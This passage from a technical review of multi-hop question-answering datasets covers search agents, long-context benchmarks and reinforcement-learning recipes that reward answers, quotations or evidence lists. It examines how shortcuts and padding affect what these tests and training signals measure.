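Search-R1 gained 9 to 14 points on the three multi-hop datasets that it had not trained on, and ReSearch gained 9 to 20. ReSearch did as well on HotpotQA as Search-R1, which had trained on it. But all four datasets consist of short factual questions that Wikipedia can answer, so the questions in the unseen datasets are similar to those used in training.

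ReSearch's lead over Search-R1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA may not come from training on the better-constructed MuSiQue, because ReSearch also received five passages per search where Search-R1 received three, and the two used different rewards and training algorithms. Both systems searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for every dataset, so their MuSiQue scores aren't comparable with scores from searches of the pooled passages.

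The gains were less reliable for smaller models. Jin and colleagues write that Search-R1 consistently beats strong baselines, but their 3-billion-parameter models scored 8.8 and 26.4 on Bamboogle, below the 32.0 of Search-o1, which only prompts the model to search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the weaker of the two scored 27.3, compared with 26.8 for a model trained the same way without search. But Chen and colleagues' ReSearch scored slightly lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA with 32 billion parameters (44.9) than with 7 billion.

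Models learned to search more often as training went on, and some of their behaviour looks like sensible research. Chen and colleagues give a training example that asks who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's political party operates. The first search returned pages on a different Martín Ramírez, so the model searched again with "political party" added. It then inferred that Pech belonged to Mexico's Labor Party, searched for the Mexican election and correctly answered Andrés Manuel López Obrador.

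Chen and colleagues present this as an example of self-correction, which it is. But Pech does not appear in the excerpts they print from the second search, which are about other Mexican politicians and the Labor Party. The model may have guessed the party, and an outcome reward would still give it full credit, because the country was right and the last search found the remaining information. A model that learns to search more may therefore not learn to check each hop.

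### Does the question give away the path?

A question such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" tells a search agent what to look up first and what to do with the result. Song, Liu and colleagues argue in *Demystifying Deep Search* (ICLR 2026) that answering such questions means carrying out a search plan, not discovering one. Their example is "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?", which lists the required lookups in reverse order. The version without hints is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" If no page states the answer directly, the agent has to think of going through Kane's brother Chad and Chad's stepmother Nicole to reach her husband, Graham Cornes.

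The objection applies to most questions in the three datasets. It is especially strong for 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose templates are so regular that Fu and colleagues' classifier identified the relations almost perfectly. Trivedi and colleagues suspected that a rival system beat IRCoT on this dataset because it has only a few predictable patterns.

But some questions leave out a step. The Lost Gravity question doesn't mention a manufacturer, so the agent has to realise that the answer depends on the manufacturer's nationality. 2WikiMultiHopQA's inference questions ask for a "paternal grandfather" without mentioning the father. In both cases, the missing step is easy to guess.

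As an alternative, Song and colleagues built WebDetective from single-hop questions about Wikipedia. They removed the direct link between the subject and the answer and looked for the shortest remaining chain of links. They kept a question only if the model Qwen3-235B failed without the evidence, succeeded with the whole chain, and failed again whenever one piece was missing. About 450 questions passed, and human reviewers accepted 200 of them, mostly with two or three hops. To prevent shortcuts, they have the agent search a copy of Wikipedia that hides each entity in the chain until the agent has visited the page before it.

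Song and colleagues tested 25 models, allowing each up to 40 tool calls per question. They also estimated how often a model had all the facts it needed. They counted a fact if the model visited the relevant page or could supply the fact from memory when asked directly. The table gives six of the results in percent.

| Model | Correct answers | Had all the facts |
|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0 | 71.0 |
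| o3 | 53.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 79.0 |
| Grok-4 | 50.5 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.5 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0 | 61.5 |

With 200 questions, the differences among the top four could be due to chance. The gap between the two columns is more informative. GPT-5 had all the facts for 158 questions. Judging from the published scores, it answered only about 88 of these correctly and declined to answer just 3 of the 200, although it lacked some of the evidence for 42. AgenticRAGTracer can show how far a search system gets along a chain, while WebDetective also shows how often a system fails when it has all the facts.

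However, a model that has the facts, in the sense that it can complete "Kane Cornes has brother ..." when prompted, may still not consider a brother when the question's hint-free wording leaves out that step. Some of what Song and colleagues classify as a failure to use evidence may therefore be a failure to discover the path.

The models also all date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. More seriously, Song and colleagues conclude that models are good at following a given path and bad at finding one, but their main results test only the finding. The low scores could also come from the hidden pages or the 32,000-token limit on context. Some chains don't prove their answers. For example, if Kane and Chad had the same mother but different fathers, the husband of Chad's stepmother would not be Kane's father. A fairer test would give models the same 200 chains in both wordings, with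 the same pages hidden, and compare the scores.

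## Do these datasets test reasoning over long contexts?

Lengthened versions of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue test whether a model can find a few scattered facts in a long text. They are weaker evidence that the model connects those facts, because most shortcuts that worked on the original datasets still work on the longer versions. Newer test suites include harder multi-step tasks, but by 2026 only some of them could still distinguish between strong models.

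### The case for lengthening them

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In 2023 many windows held a few thousand tokens, and by 2024 some developers claimed a million. The usual check on such claims was the needle-in-a-haystack test. In a typical example from *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) hide the sentence "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345" in a long run of essays, then ask for the magic number for long-context. The question repeats words from the hidden sentence, so a model can find the sentence by matching words. Most models of 2024 did this almost perfectly.

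Matching works less well on a multi-hop question. The Namibia question does not contain the name "Nujoma", so a model that follows the chain must find one passage before it knows what to look for in the rest of the text. The three datasets are also convenient for experiments because they mark the gold passages, which lets an experimenter move the evidence, and because their answers are short and easy to check. The experimenter can add distractors without changing the question, so a drop in score can be attributed to the longer text rather than a harder question.

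*LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) takes 200 questions from each of the three datasets and lengthens their contexts by replacing the short paragraphs with the complete Wikipedia texts they came from. It starts with the texts that contain the evidence, adds distractor texts up to a maximum length, then shuffles them all. The table gives the average lengths and the F1 scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long outdated.

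| Dataset | Average length in words | F1 with the text | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9,151 | 51.6 | 31.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 4,887 | 37.7 | 28.9 |
| MuSiQue | 11,214 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

Each closed-book score, obtained without giving the model any text, was more than half the score with the text. Bai and colleagues suggest subtracting the closed-book score, which leaves gains of only 9 to 20 points.

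Using complete articles also undoes some of the checks made on the original questions. Ho and colleagues checked that the passage on the 7th Earl of Exeter did not mention the 5th, but they looked only at the article's summary. MuSiQue's filter likewise ran on short paragraphs. A full biography of Nujoma would probably say both that he was Namibia's first president and who succeeded him, which would turn a two-hop question into a one-hop question.

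### Multi-step tasks in later suites

RULER has 13 tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Its question-answering tasks take questions from SQuAD and HotpotQA, as *Predicting Future Utility* (2026) describes, and pad them with paragraphs drawn at random from the same dataset. To test multi-step reasoning, Hsieh and colleagues added a variable-tracking task. The text contains statements such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2", scattered among filler, and the model must list every variable with the value 12345. The model can't answer from memory or skip a link, but because each link repeats a variable's name exactly, it can follow the chain by matching words.

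In BABILong, the needed facts share fewer words with the question. Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) hid simple statements about people and objects among sentences from old books, in contexts of up to 10 million tokens. To answer "Where is the milk?", a model has to connect "Mary got the milk there" with "Mary travelled to the hallway". A search for "milk" finds only the first, much as a search on the Lost Gravity question finds the roller coaster but not its manufacturer.

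Questions that needed more facts were harder even without any book text. The median model correctly answered 99% of the questions that needed one fact, 64% of those that needed two and 38% of those that needed three. With book text added, no model stayed above 85% on the two-fact questions. The models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but they show that testing only on long contexts can hide a weakness that models already have on short ones.

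*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also uses HotpotQA, but its padding is better than RULER's random paragraphs because it is on the question's topic. The benchmark combines the two gold passages with passages that a search engine returned for the question, leaving out any that contained the answer, to fill up to 128,000 tokens.

Two other suites do not use the Wikipedia questions. One is Loong, which *Leave No Document Behind* (2024) introduced. Its questions are about sets of financial reports, legal cases and academic papers, and every document in a set is relevant. One of its four question types requires a chain of reasoning across documents. In the others, according to *Realize What Matters* (2026), the model must locate one fact among similar ones, compare values, or group evidence from several sources.

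For LongBench v2, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) had people upload long documents they had read and write multiple-choice questions about them. The team rejected a question if three models all got it right or if a human reviewer solved it within three minutes. The final set has 503 questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, including novels, contracts and code. Experts with 15 minutes per question got 53.7% right. The team, some of whom also built the first LongBench, criticised earlier benchmarks for asking questions whose answers a model can copy from the text, and for relying on scores such as F1. Both criticisms apply to the lengthened multi-hop datasets.

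### Does it matter where the evidence sits?

MuSiQue marks its gold passages, so researchers can test whether a model overlooks evidence in certain positions. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, ACL 2026) tests this on 1,246 two-hop questions, each with two gold passages and 16 distractors. It divides the 18 passage positions into a beginning, middle and end of six each.

In the first of two tests, both gold passages were in the same third of the context, with one at the start of that third and the other between one and five places later. In the second, the gold passages were in different thirds. Scores are exact match, which is strict for models that answer in sentences. Softer scoring would have added roughly 8 to 15 points.

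Scores depended more on which third of the context held the two passages than on the distance between them. Moving both passages to another third changed scores by 8.3 points on average, while moving them apart within a third changed scores by 1.9. Scores were usually highest when the passages were at the beginning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absolute position governs performance. In contrast, earlier work such as *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) found that scores fell steadily as the facts moved apart.

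Their supplementary results fit this less well. On 2WikiMultiHopQA's inference questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 36.6 when the gold passages were the first two in the context and 25.0 when the second was five places after the first. So for some questions, either the distance between the passages or their exact position within a third of the context still matters.

When the evidence was split between a good third and a bad one, the good third did not make up for the bad one. Zhang and colleagues call this the "weakest link effect" and write that performance collapses to the level of the least visible evidence. The table compares their scores for split evidence with the two scores one might expect.

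| Model and placement | Split score | Average of the two thirds | Weaker third alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, beginning and middle | 21.5 | 24.2 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, beginning and middle | 30.1 | 31.9 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, beginning and end | 29.1 | 31.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, middle and end | 27.7 | 27.9 | 27.6 |

Where the scores for the two thirds differ, the split score is roughly halfway between their average and the weaker one, so "collapse" is too strong. If the model notices each passage independently, with a probability that depends on its third, the split score should be the square root of the product of the two same-third scores, which is 23.6 for Ministral-8B. The measured score is 21.5, so splitting the evidence lowered the score slightly more than independent misses would.

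A model can fail because it overlooks one of the passages it needs or because it reads both and doesn't connect them. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues told the model the numbers of the two gold passages and instructed it to rely on them. On MuSiQue, this raised scores by 2 to 7 points when the evidence was at the beginning, and by 5 to 12 points when it was in the middle or at the end. The gap in scores between positions shrank, so much of it came from overlooked passages. The instruction also narrows 18 candidates to two, which makes the rest of the task easier. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the gain as an upper limit on the number of points lost to overlooked passages.

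They also gave the models only the two gold passages. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.5 this way, about 17 points above its average of 23.3 among the distractors, and naming the gold passages recovered about 10 of those points. Overlooked evidence explains why scores vary with position, but most of the model's failures remained even when it had nothing to search for. The strict scoring probably accounts for some of those failures.

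Directing models to the wrong passages could lower their scores. When the instruction named two distractors, Qwen2.5-14B's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA's compositional questions fell from 41.6 to 28.0 with the evidence at the beginning of the context. Wrong directions did little damage on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because NeoQA's facts can be looked up in any order, while MuSiQue's form a chain. But NeoQA is also multiple-choice, and the options may have helped the models find the right passages despite the instruction.

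Qwen3-8B, which can reason in writing before it answers, did about as well with all 18 passages as with the two gold ones alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to checking, since the model writes several times as much text and can catch its own mistakes. A simpler explanation is that writing down the first step gives the model the name it needs to find the next passage, wherever that passage is. For example, one question is which county the racing driver Lloyd Dane's birthplace is in. Once a model has written that Dane was born in Eldon, Missouri, it can look for the passage on Eldon. They didn't test either explanation.

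Naming the gold passages still raised the reasoning model's MuSiQue scores by 3 to 5 points, so it too had missed some evidence. The study tested only one reasoning model, and no model had more than 32 billion parameters. The context was also short, with 18 short passages compared with the 20 that MuSiQue supplies. The results show that position matters even at that length, but not how a strong reasoning model behaves at 100,000 tokens.

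### Which tests still separate models?

The single-needle test stopped distinguishing between good models in 2024. By then, RULER scores were also near the maximum, with Gemini 1.5 Pro averaging 96.7 at 4,000 tokens and 94.4 at 128,000. RULER is still useful for comparing weaker models. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) uses it alongside HELMET to compare weak models early in their training, and finds that the two benchmarks agree closely.

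Evidence on Loong's difficulty is mixed. According to *SPD-RAG* (2026), even strong models reach only modest scores on it. But when Tao and colleagues gave 100 Loong questions to the three 2026 models from their audit, the models scored 80, 80 and 81. These scores leave room for improvement but are too close to show which model is best. Some researchers now use Loong more strictly, as in *Realize What Matters*, which drops the shortest contexts and counts an answer as correct only if the judge gives it full marks.

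LongBench v2 separates models a little. Tao and colleagues ran 16 models on 216 of its questions, and the scores ranged from 58.3% to 72.2%. With that many questions, chance alone can move a score near 65% by about six points either way. Twelve of the 16 models were within six points of one another, so most of the order could change in another run.

They then built a new set, REALHOP-LongBench, with one question for each of the 216. The source question only guides the style of the task. The program invents a chain of facts, builds competing chains in the same way as for REALHOP-MuSiQue, and scatters the sentences through the long documents. Prompts run from about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. The table shows some of the results in percent. The first two columns use the same multiple-choice format, and the last averages three runs in which models had to write the answer themselves.

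| Model | LongBench v2 questions | REALHOP-LongBench, multiple choice | REALHOP-LongBench, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 | 94.4 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1 | 75.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.8 | 79.6 | 52.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3 | 60.2 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.1 | 50.0 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.2 | 38.9 | 29.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.7 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Gap between best and worst of all 16 | 13.9 | 59.2 | 56.5 |

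The gap between the best and worst models grew from 13.9 points to 59.2 with the format unchanged, so the format can't explain the increase. Across the three runs with written answers, nearly all the models' scores stayed within about six points, so chance can't explain it either.

The ranking also changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from first place on the source questions to 12th on the new ones with written answers, and Grok 4.5 fell from fifth to 13th. Both had scored higher than their successors, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.6, on the source questions, but they scored lower than them on the new ones. This would be expected if the new questions measure an ability that developers have been improving and the old ranking was partly noise.

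The comparison can't show that Gemini 3.5 Flash owed its first place to shortcuts, because REALHOP-LongBench replaced the questions altogether, whereas REALHOP-MuSiQue kept each question's structure. LongBench v2 also covers code, dialogue and learning a new language from a vocabulary book. A model may be good at these tasks but poor at tracing a chain of invented facts.

Deletion tests show that REALHOP-LongBench questions depend more on the text than LongBench v2 questions do. When Tao and colleagues removed the evidence for one hop at a time, 96.5% to 98.1% of the deletions, averaged over questions, turned a right answer wrong. When they deleted a random continuous fifth of each context, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.3 points on LongBench v2 and by 11 to 24 points on REALHOP-LongBench.

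If a question depends on one place in the text, a random deletion should remove that place one time in five. On a separate sample of 100 LongBench v2 questions, only 8% to 13% of such deletions turned a right answer wrong. For many of the questions, the models must have found the evidence in more than one place or chosen the right option without it. The same deletions lowered scores on Loong by 17 to 22 points, which is consistent with its design, since every document in it matters.

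### What does padding leave out?

One objection to lengthened datasets is that padding adds text without adding reasoning. A two-hop question still has two hops at 128,000 tokens, and the shortcuts remain, as they did when Min and colleagues added 500 passages to HotpotQA. If a model's score holds as the text grows, the model can still find what it needs, but that may be only the last passage in the chain. Finding evidence is part of multi-hop reasoning, however, when a model needs the first passage to recognise the second. Removing the shortcuts therefore matters more than adding length, and REALHOP-LongBench both removes shortcuts and adds length.

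Irrelevant padding may also be easy to ignore. In BABILong, the hidden sentences are short and look nothing like the books around them. Kuratov and colleagues added a built-in memory to a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and trained the resulting models on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. The models stayed accurate on far longer texts and beat GPT-4, presumably because they had learned what the planted sentences look like. When Bai and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo only seven 200-word extracts from each LongBench text, chosen by a search engine, its F1 was higher than with the full text on 2WikiMultiHopQA (44.9 against 37.7) and MuSiQue (30.4 against 26.9), but lower on HotpotQA.

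How strong this objection is depends on the padding. When Hsieh and colleagues used similar needles as all the filler in a needle test, the score of Yi-34B, a 2023 model, fell by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens. HELMET's on-topic passages fall between unrelated filler and similar needles. Yen and colleagues found that, at 128,000 tokens, HotpotQA separated models much better than the single-needle test, on which most models scored either perfectly or near zero.

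The third objection is that questions with short factual answers don't test much of what people do with long texts, such as summarising them or drawing many sources together. Yen and colleagues' results support this. As the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o's average on HotpotQA and three single-hop datasets fell only from 73.9 to 70.2, but its score for ranking passages by relevance fell from 86.9 to 50.0. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 74.0 to 56.2 on the question-answering datasets and from 44.3 to 7.5 when it had to write longer answers with citations. Both models are outdated, but a model can evidently handle long contexts on one task and fail on another.

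Even so, Yen and colleagues recommend the padded question-answering datasets for quick checks during development. Across 35 models, HotpotQA scores correlated almost linearly with scores on questions about whole novels, and more closely than needle test scores did. Because the models varied widely in strength, this may largely reflect that better models do better at everything, and the correlation is a poor guide to how the best few rank. Yen and colleagues also recommend these datasets because they cost less to score. They had GPT-4o compare each summary with a reference claim by claim, but for HotpotQA they only had to check whether the answer appeared in the output.

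## How are the datasets used to train long-context reasoning?

Researchers pad the questions with thousands of tokens of other text, have a model attempt each one several times, and reward the attempts that end in the right answer. Multi-hop questions suit this kind of reinforcement learning because a program can check a short answer such as "Mumbai" or "1952", while the model still has to search a long text for the evidence. Some groups also reward intermediate steps, such as finding the right passages. In every direct comparison below, adding these rewards improved results by 1 to 5 points over rewarding only the answer.

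These experiments use open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Their scores are useful for comparing training methods but don't show what current AI can do.

### How eight attempts become a learning signal

Most of these recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant of it. The model attempts the same question several times, often eight, and each attempt gets a reward *r*. With a simple outcome reward, *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The learning signal for an attempt, its "advantage", is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

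*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*₈) / 8

If three of the eight attempts are right, the average score is 3/8 = 0.375. Each right attempt scores 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 above the average, and each wrong one scores 0.375 below it. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences and with a limit on how much one update can change the model.

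| Right attempts out of 8 | Signal for each right attempt | Signal for each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 3 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If the eight attempts are all correct or all wrong, the signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even though it has processed a long text eight times.

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences unchanged. *LoongRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *QwenLong-L1* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divide them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With three correct attempts, the standard deviation is 0.48, so the signals become about 1.3 and −0.8.

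Every word in an attempt gets the same training signal. If a model correctly works out that Sam Nujoma was Namibia's first president but then misreads who succeeded him, the answer is wrong, and training makes the correct first step less likely along with the mistake. This should average out over many attempts, because correct first steps occur more often in right attempts than in wrong ones, but it slows learning.

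The signal also gets weaker as questions need more evidence. Suppose a model finds each passage it needs half the time and answers correctly only if it finds them all. On two-hop questions, a quarter of its attempts succeed, and in about 10% of groups of eight attempts, all eight fail. On four-hop questions, one attempt in 16 succeeds, and all eight fail in about 60% of groups. *LongRLVR* (2026) named this kind of problem the "vanishing grounding gradient" and proposed an extra reward for picking out the relevant parts of the text.

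### Which questions are worth training on?

Before training, several teams remove questions that the model always or never answers correctly, because these teach it nothing. Wang and colleagues started with 277,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, about the size of the three training sets combined. They had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answer each question eight times and kept the roughly 72,000 that it answered correctly at least once but not every time.

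Dropping the questions that the model never answered correctly probably removed many with wrong reference answers. But the filter does little against shortcuts. If a model guesses independently each time on a yes/no question, the chance that all eight guesses are right or all eight are wrong is 2/256, or less than 1%. A question that the model can only guess at therefore looks moderately difficult and nearly always stays in. The original pool contained many such questions, because about 60% of it came from 2WikiMultiHopQA.

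For MemAgent, Yu and colleagues instead filtered out HotpotQA questions that models could answer from memory. They removed a question if either of two 7-billion-parameter models could answer it without any accompanying text in at least one of two tries. This removed about half of the 80,000 questions they checked. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since random guessing gets a yes/no question right at least once in two tries 75% of the time, but removing guessable questions does little harm.

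### Recipes that reward only the answer

The table summarises what six recipes trained on. Two of them use less of the three datasets than one might expect.

| Recipe | Training questions | Context in tokens | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwenLong-L1 | 1,591, of which 200 from MuSiQue | up to 60,000 | the answer |
| MemAgent | 32,768 from HotpotQA, then 2,560 mixed | about 28,000, then up to 60,000 | the answer |
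| LoongRL | 15,000 from the three datasets, plus 6,024 retrieval and math tasks | about 16,000, shorter for math | the answer |
| LongR | 2,000 in MemAgent's style, plus QwenLong-L1's set | 16,000, then 32,000 | the answer, format and quotations |
| MAVEN | 6,000 from the three datasets, plus 3,000 from LongRLVR | 8,000 to 64,000 | the answer and each change to a list of evidence |
| LongTraceRL | 2,815 new questions about Wikipedia | 128,000 | the answer and the entities named on the way |

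MuSiQue makes up about an eighth of the training set in QwenLong-L1. The rest consists of 600 questions about numbers in financial and similar documents, 600 logic questions written by another model, and 200 questions from a different multi-hop dataset. The model is rewarded if its answer matches the reference exactly or if a small judge model accepts it. Wan and colleagues trained first on texts of up to 20,000 tokens and then up to 60,000, carrying over the questions that the model had never answered correctly.

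Their 32-billion-parameter model, which could already write out its reasoning, averaged 65.6 on seven long-document benchmarks before any further training. Fine-tuning on worked examples raised the average to 68.7, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 70.7. So the worked examples, which don't come from the three datasets, produced about three of the five points gained.

MemAgent relies much more heavily on HotpotQA. Each training question comes with about 200 Wikipedia paragraphs, most of them drawn at random from other HotpotQA questions, as in RULER. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time, rewrites a memory of up to 1,024 tokens after each chunk, and finally answers from the memory alone. Only the final answer is rewarded, but the reward also trains every memory update that led to it.

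On HotpotQA questions padded to about 112,000 tokens, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 32.8% when it read the whole text at once. The trained version, MemAgent, which reads in chunks, scored 79.7%, and still scored 71.9% at 3.5 million tokens. Training contributed as well as chunking, since an untrained model using the same memory scheme declined much more as the texts grew. But the test has only 128 questions, and search finds the relevant paragraphs easily. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model, given eight paragraphs picked by a search engine, came within five points of the MemAgent of the same size at every length up to 896,000 tokens. The random paragraphs used as padding are weak distractors, so a model has little need to know the bridge entity to recognize the relevant paragraphs.

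One of MemAgent's failures shows how hard it can be to connect facts when a model reads each chunk only once. The model was asked where Sachin Warrier's former employer has its headquarters. It read that Tata Consultancy Services is based in Mumbai before anything had connected the company to Warrier. It tried to note this, but its memory was already full of irrelevant facts and the end of the note was cut off. When it read more than 140 chunks later that Warrier had worked for the company, the fact about Mumbai was no longer in its memory.

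**LoongRL** makes padded questions harder by hiding them. Its construction, called KeyChain, works like this for the Namibia question:

1. The program pads the question's passages to about 16,000 tokens with documents from questions that the pass-rate filter had rejected.
2. It scatters pairs of random 32-character strings through the text. One pair links key A1 to key A2, another links A2 to A3, and the last links A3 to "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"
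3. It adds other chains of keys that end in questions taken from elsewhere in the dataset.
4. The prompt gives the model only the key A1 and tells it to follow the chain, find the question and answer it.

The model trained on 7,500 of these hidden questions and 7,500 ordinary padded ones, split equally among the datasets. Wang and colleagues added math problems and simple retrieval tasks to preserve the model's other skills. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's results on LongBench, in percent. The middle row comes from a run that replaced the hidden questions with the same number of ordinary ones. The average also includes two datasets about stories and scientific papers.

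| Training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 50.5 | 34.0 | 48.9 |
| Ordinary padded questions | 80.3 | 84.7 | 58.5 | 66.2 |
| Including hidden questions | 83.1 | 91.1 | 65.6 | 72.4 |

The full recipe gained 23.5 points, and training without hidden questions gained 17.3. The 14-billion-parameter model improved by a similar amount, from 53.1 to 74.2. Part of the gain probably comes from simply learning to reason in writing. An existing model of the same size that had learned this mainly on short problems scored 64.9 on the same test without long-context reinforcement learning.

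Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit of KeyChain to a pattern of planning, retrieving, reasoning and rechecking, which they illustrate with sample answers. The hidden chain forces the model to take several steps before it can start answering, but the model can follow the keys by matching strings, as in RULER's variable tracking. Once it has found the question, any shortcut that worked on the original question still works.

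In training, an answer earns the reward if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. A correct answer therefore isn't penalized for extra words, but "John Cecil" would earn the full reward on the Earl of Exeter question, where the answer is "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter", and so would "Delhi or Mumbai" on the Warrier question. In a comparison of four scoring rules, this one led to the best average on LongBench (72.4), ahead of exact match (69.2), a judge model (65.2) and F1 (65.1). Its whole advantage over exact match came from the two datasets on stories and scientific papers. On the three multi-hop datasets it averaged 79.9 and exact match averaged 80.1, so exact match did just as well for short names and dates.

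### When the reward pays for a shortcut

An outcome reward favours whichever method gets the right answer more often. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times. In four attempts it works through the whole chain and gets two right. In the other four it jumps to the last hop and gets three right. The average reward over all eight is 0.625. Full chains average 0.125 below that and shortcuts 0.125 above it, so training will make the shortcut more common, even though half of the full chains reached the right answer.

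A model learns to skip hops whenever skipping succeeds more often than chaining. Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue's filter to prevent this, but they ran it with 20 short passages per question, and padding the context with more text can make skipping the more successful strategy. If padding lowers a model's success rate on each hop from 90% to 80%, its success rate on a full three-hop chain falls from 73% to 51%, because it has to search the longer text three times. A shortcut that needs only one search falls from 60% to 53%, so it now succeeds more often than the full chain.

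When the two methods succeed equally often, an outcome reward gives them the same average score. *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a model had to identify the song "Just Dance" on the way to an answer but used "Love Game" instead. Both songs presumably lead to the same person, so the model still answered "Moroccan-Swedish" correctly and earned full marks.

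### Rewarding quotations: LongR

Methods that reward individual steps are meant to fix this. They differ mainly in what counts as a good step and in whether someone has to mark the evidence beforehand.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, a different team from MemAgent's, need no marked evidence. They ask the model to copy relevant passages into its reasoning word for word and have a second, frozen model score each quotation. The score compares how surprising the quoted text is with and without the document:

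reward for a quotation = 1 − *L*(quotation given the question and document) / *L*(quotation alone)

Here *L* is the average negative log-probability the second model assigns to each token, so it is higher for text that is harder to predict. A commonplace sentence is fairly predictable even without the document, so quoting it adds little to the reward. A sentence with an unusual name or code is hard to predict alone but easy to predict with the document in view. In one example from the paper, a commonplace sentence scored 0.38 and the sentence with the needed code scored 0.91. The model receives the average score of its quotations, so copying more text doesn't help unless the extra text scores well. A right answer is worth 2 points, the correct format 1, and the quotations at most 1.

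The weakness of this reward is that any accurate copy of rare text becomes predictable once the model has the document, even if that text is irrelevant to the question. In LongR's controlled tests, irrelevant sentences with rare names or numbers also earned positive rewards, although the relevant sentence always scored higher, by 0.25 to 0.40 on average. The reward therefore favours relevant evidence but doesn't penalise irrelevant quotations, and it doesn't check whether the model connects the passages it quotes.

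LongR trained on padded questions made by MemAgent's method, 1,000 at each of two lengths, and added QwenLong-L1's set in the second stage. Its only MuSiQue questions are therefore the 200 in that set. A base version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on general examples scored 26.6 on LongBench v2 before reinforcement learning, 32.8 after training with an outcome reward, and 36.2 when a further reward was added. Guessing would score about 25.

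The instruction to quote, which the outcome-only model didn't have, doesn't explain the gain alone, since a second control with the same instruction but no extra reward scored 31.8. When the extra reward left out the division by the quotation's original surprise, the score was 32.4, no better than with the outcome reward alone. The paper suggests that this version encourages a model to pick long-winded or obscure text.

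### Rewarding changes to a list of evidence: MAVEN

Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, have the model keep a list of evidence as it works. It can add a passage, drop one, explain how two of them fit together, or answer. A frozen model then measures how much the list helps predict the right answer. If *L*(*E*) is that model's average surprise at the right answer given the question and evidence *E*, the value of the evidence is

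*V*(*E*) = (*L*(no evidence) − *L*(*E*)) / *L*(no evidence)

(The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) A value near 1 means the evidence makes the answer almost certain, and 0 means it doesn't help.

They also screen training questions for shortcuts this way, discarding a question if any single gold passage has more than 80% of the value of all the gold passages together. Suppose the two gold passages for the Namibia question together have a value of 0.9, which makes the threshold 0.72. They discard the question if the passage on Pohamba alone has a value of 0.8, but keep it if that value is 0.5. This would probably remove the bonobo question, since the passage on bonobos gives the animal's former name by itself. But they check only one passage at a time, so a three-hop question that needs just two of its three passages can get through.

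Gao and Marttinen took 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4,000 from MuSiQue, after dropping those that a 30-billion-parameter model answered correctly on all or none of eight tries. They padded the contexts to between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens. A larger model wrote some of the distractors as partial chains that share people, relations or answer types with the true chain but lead to a wrong conclusion. Bhuiya and colleagues used similar false chains to test models rather than train them.

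The invented values for the Namibia question can also illustrate how steps are rewarded. Suppose the passage naming Nujoma as first president has a value of only 0.05 by itself.

- **Adding.** If the model adds the Nujoma passage first, the list's value rises by just 0.05. That would undervalue a passage the chain needs, so the model also gets credit in hindsight. Without the Nujoma passage, the final list's value would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, a loss of 0.4. The reward weights the immediate gain by 0.6 and the hindsight credit by 0.4, which gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.19.
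- **Linking.** If the model explains how the two passages fit together, it earns the amount by which they are worth more together than apart, 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.35.
- **Dropping.** Removing a misleading passage earns the resulting rise in value, and removing a useful one costs the model the same way.

Each of these rewards applies only to the words that made the change, so a model that adds a bad passage and later removes it can receive a negative reward for adding it and a positive one for removing it.

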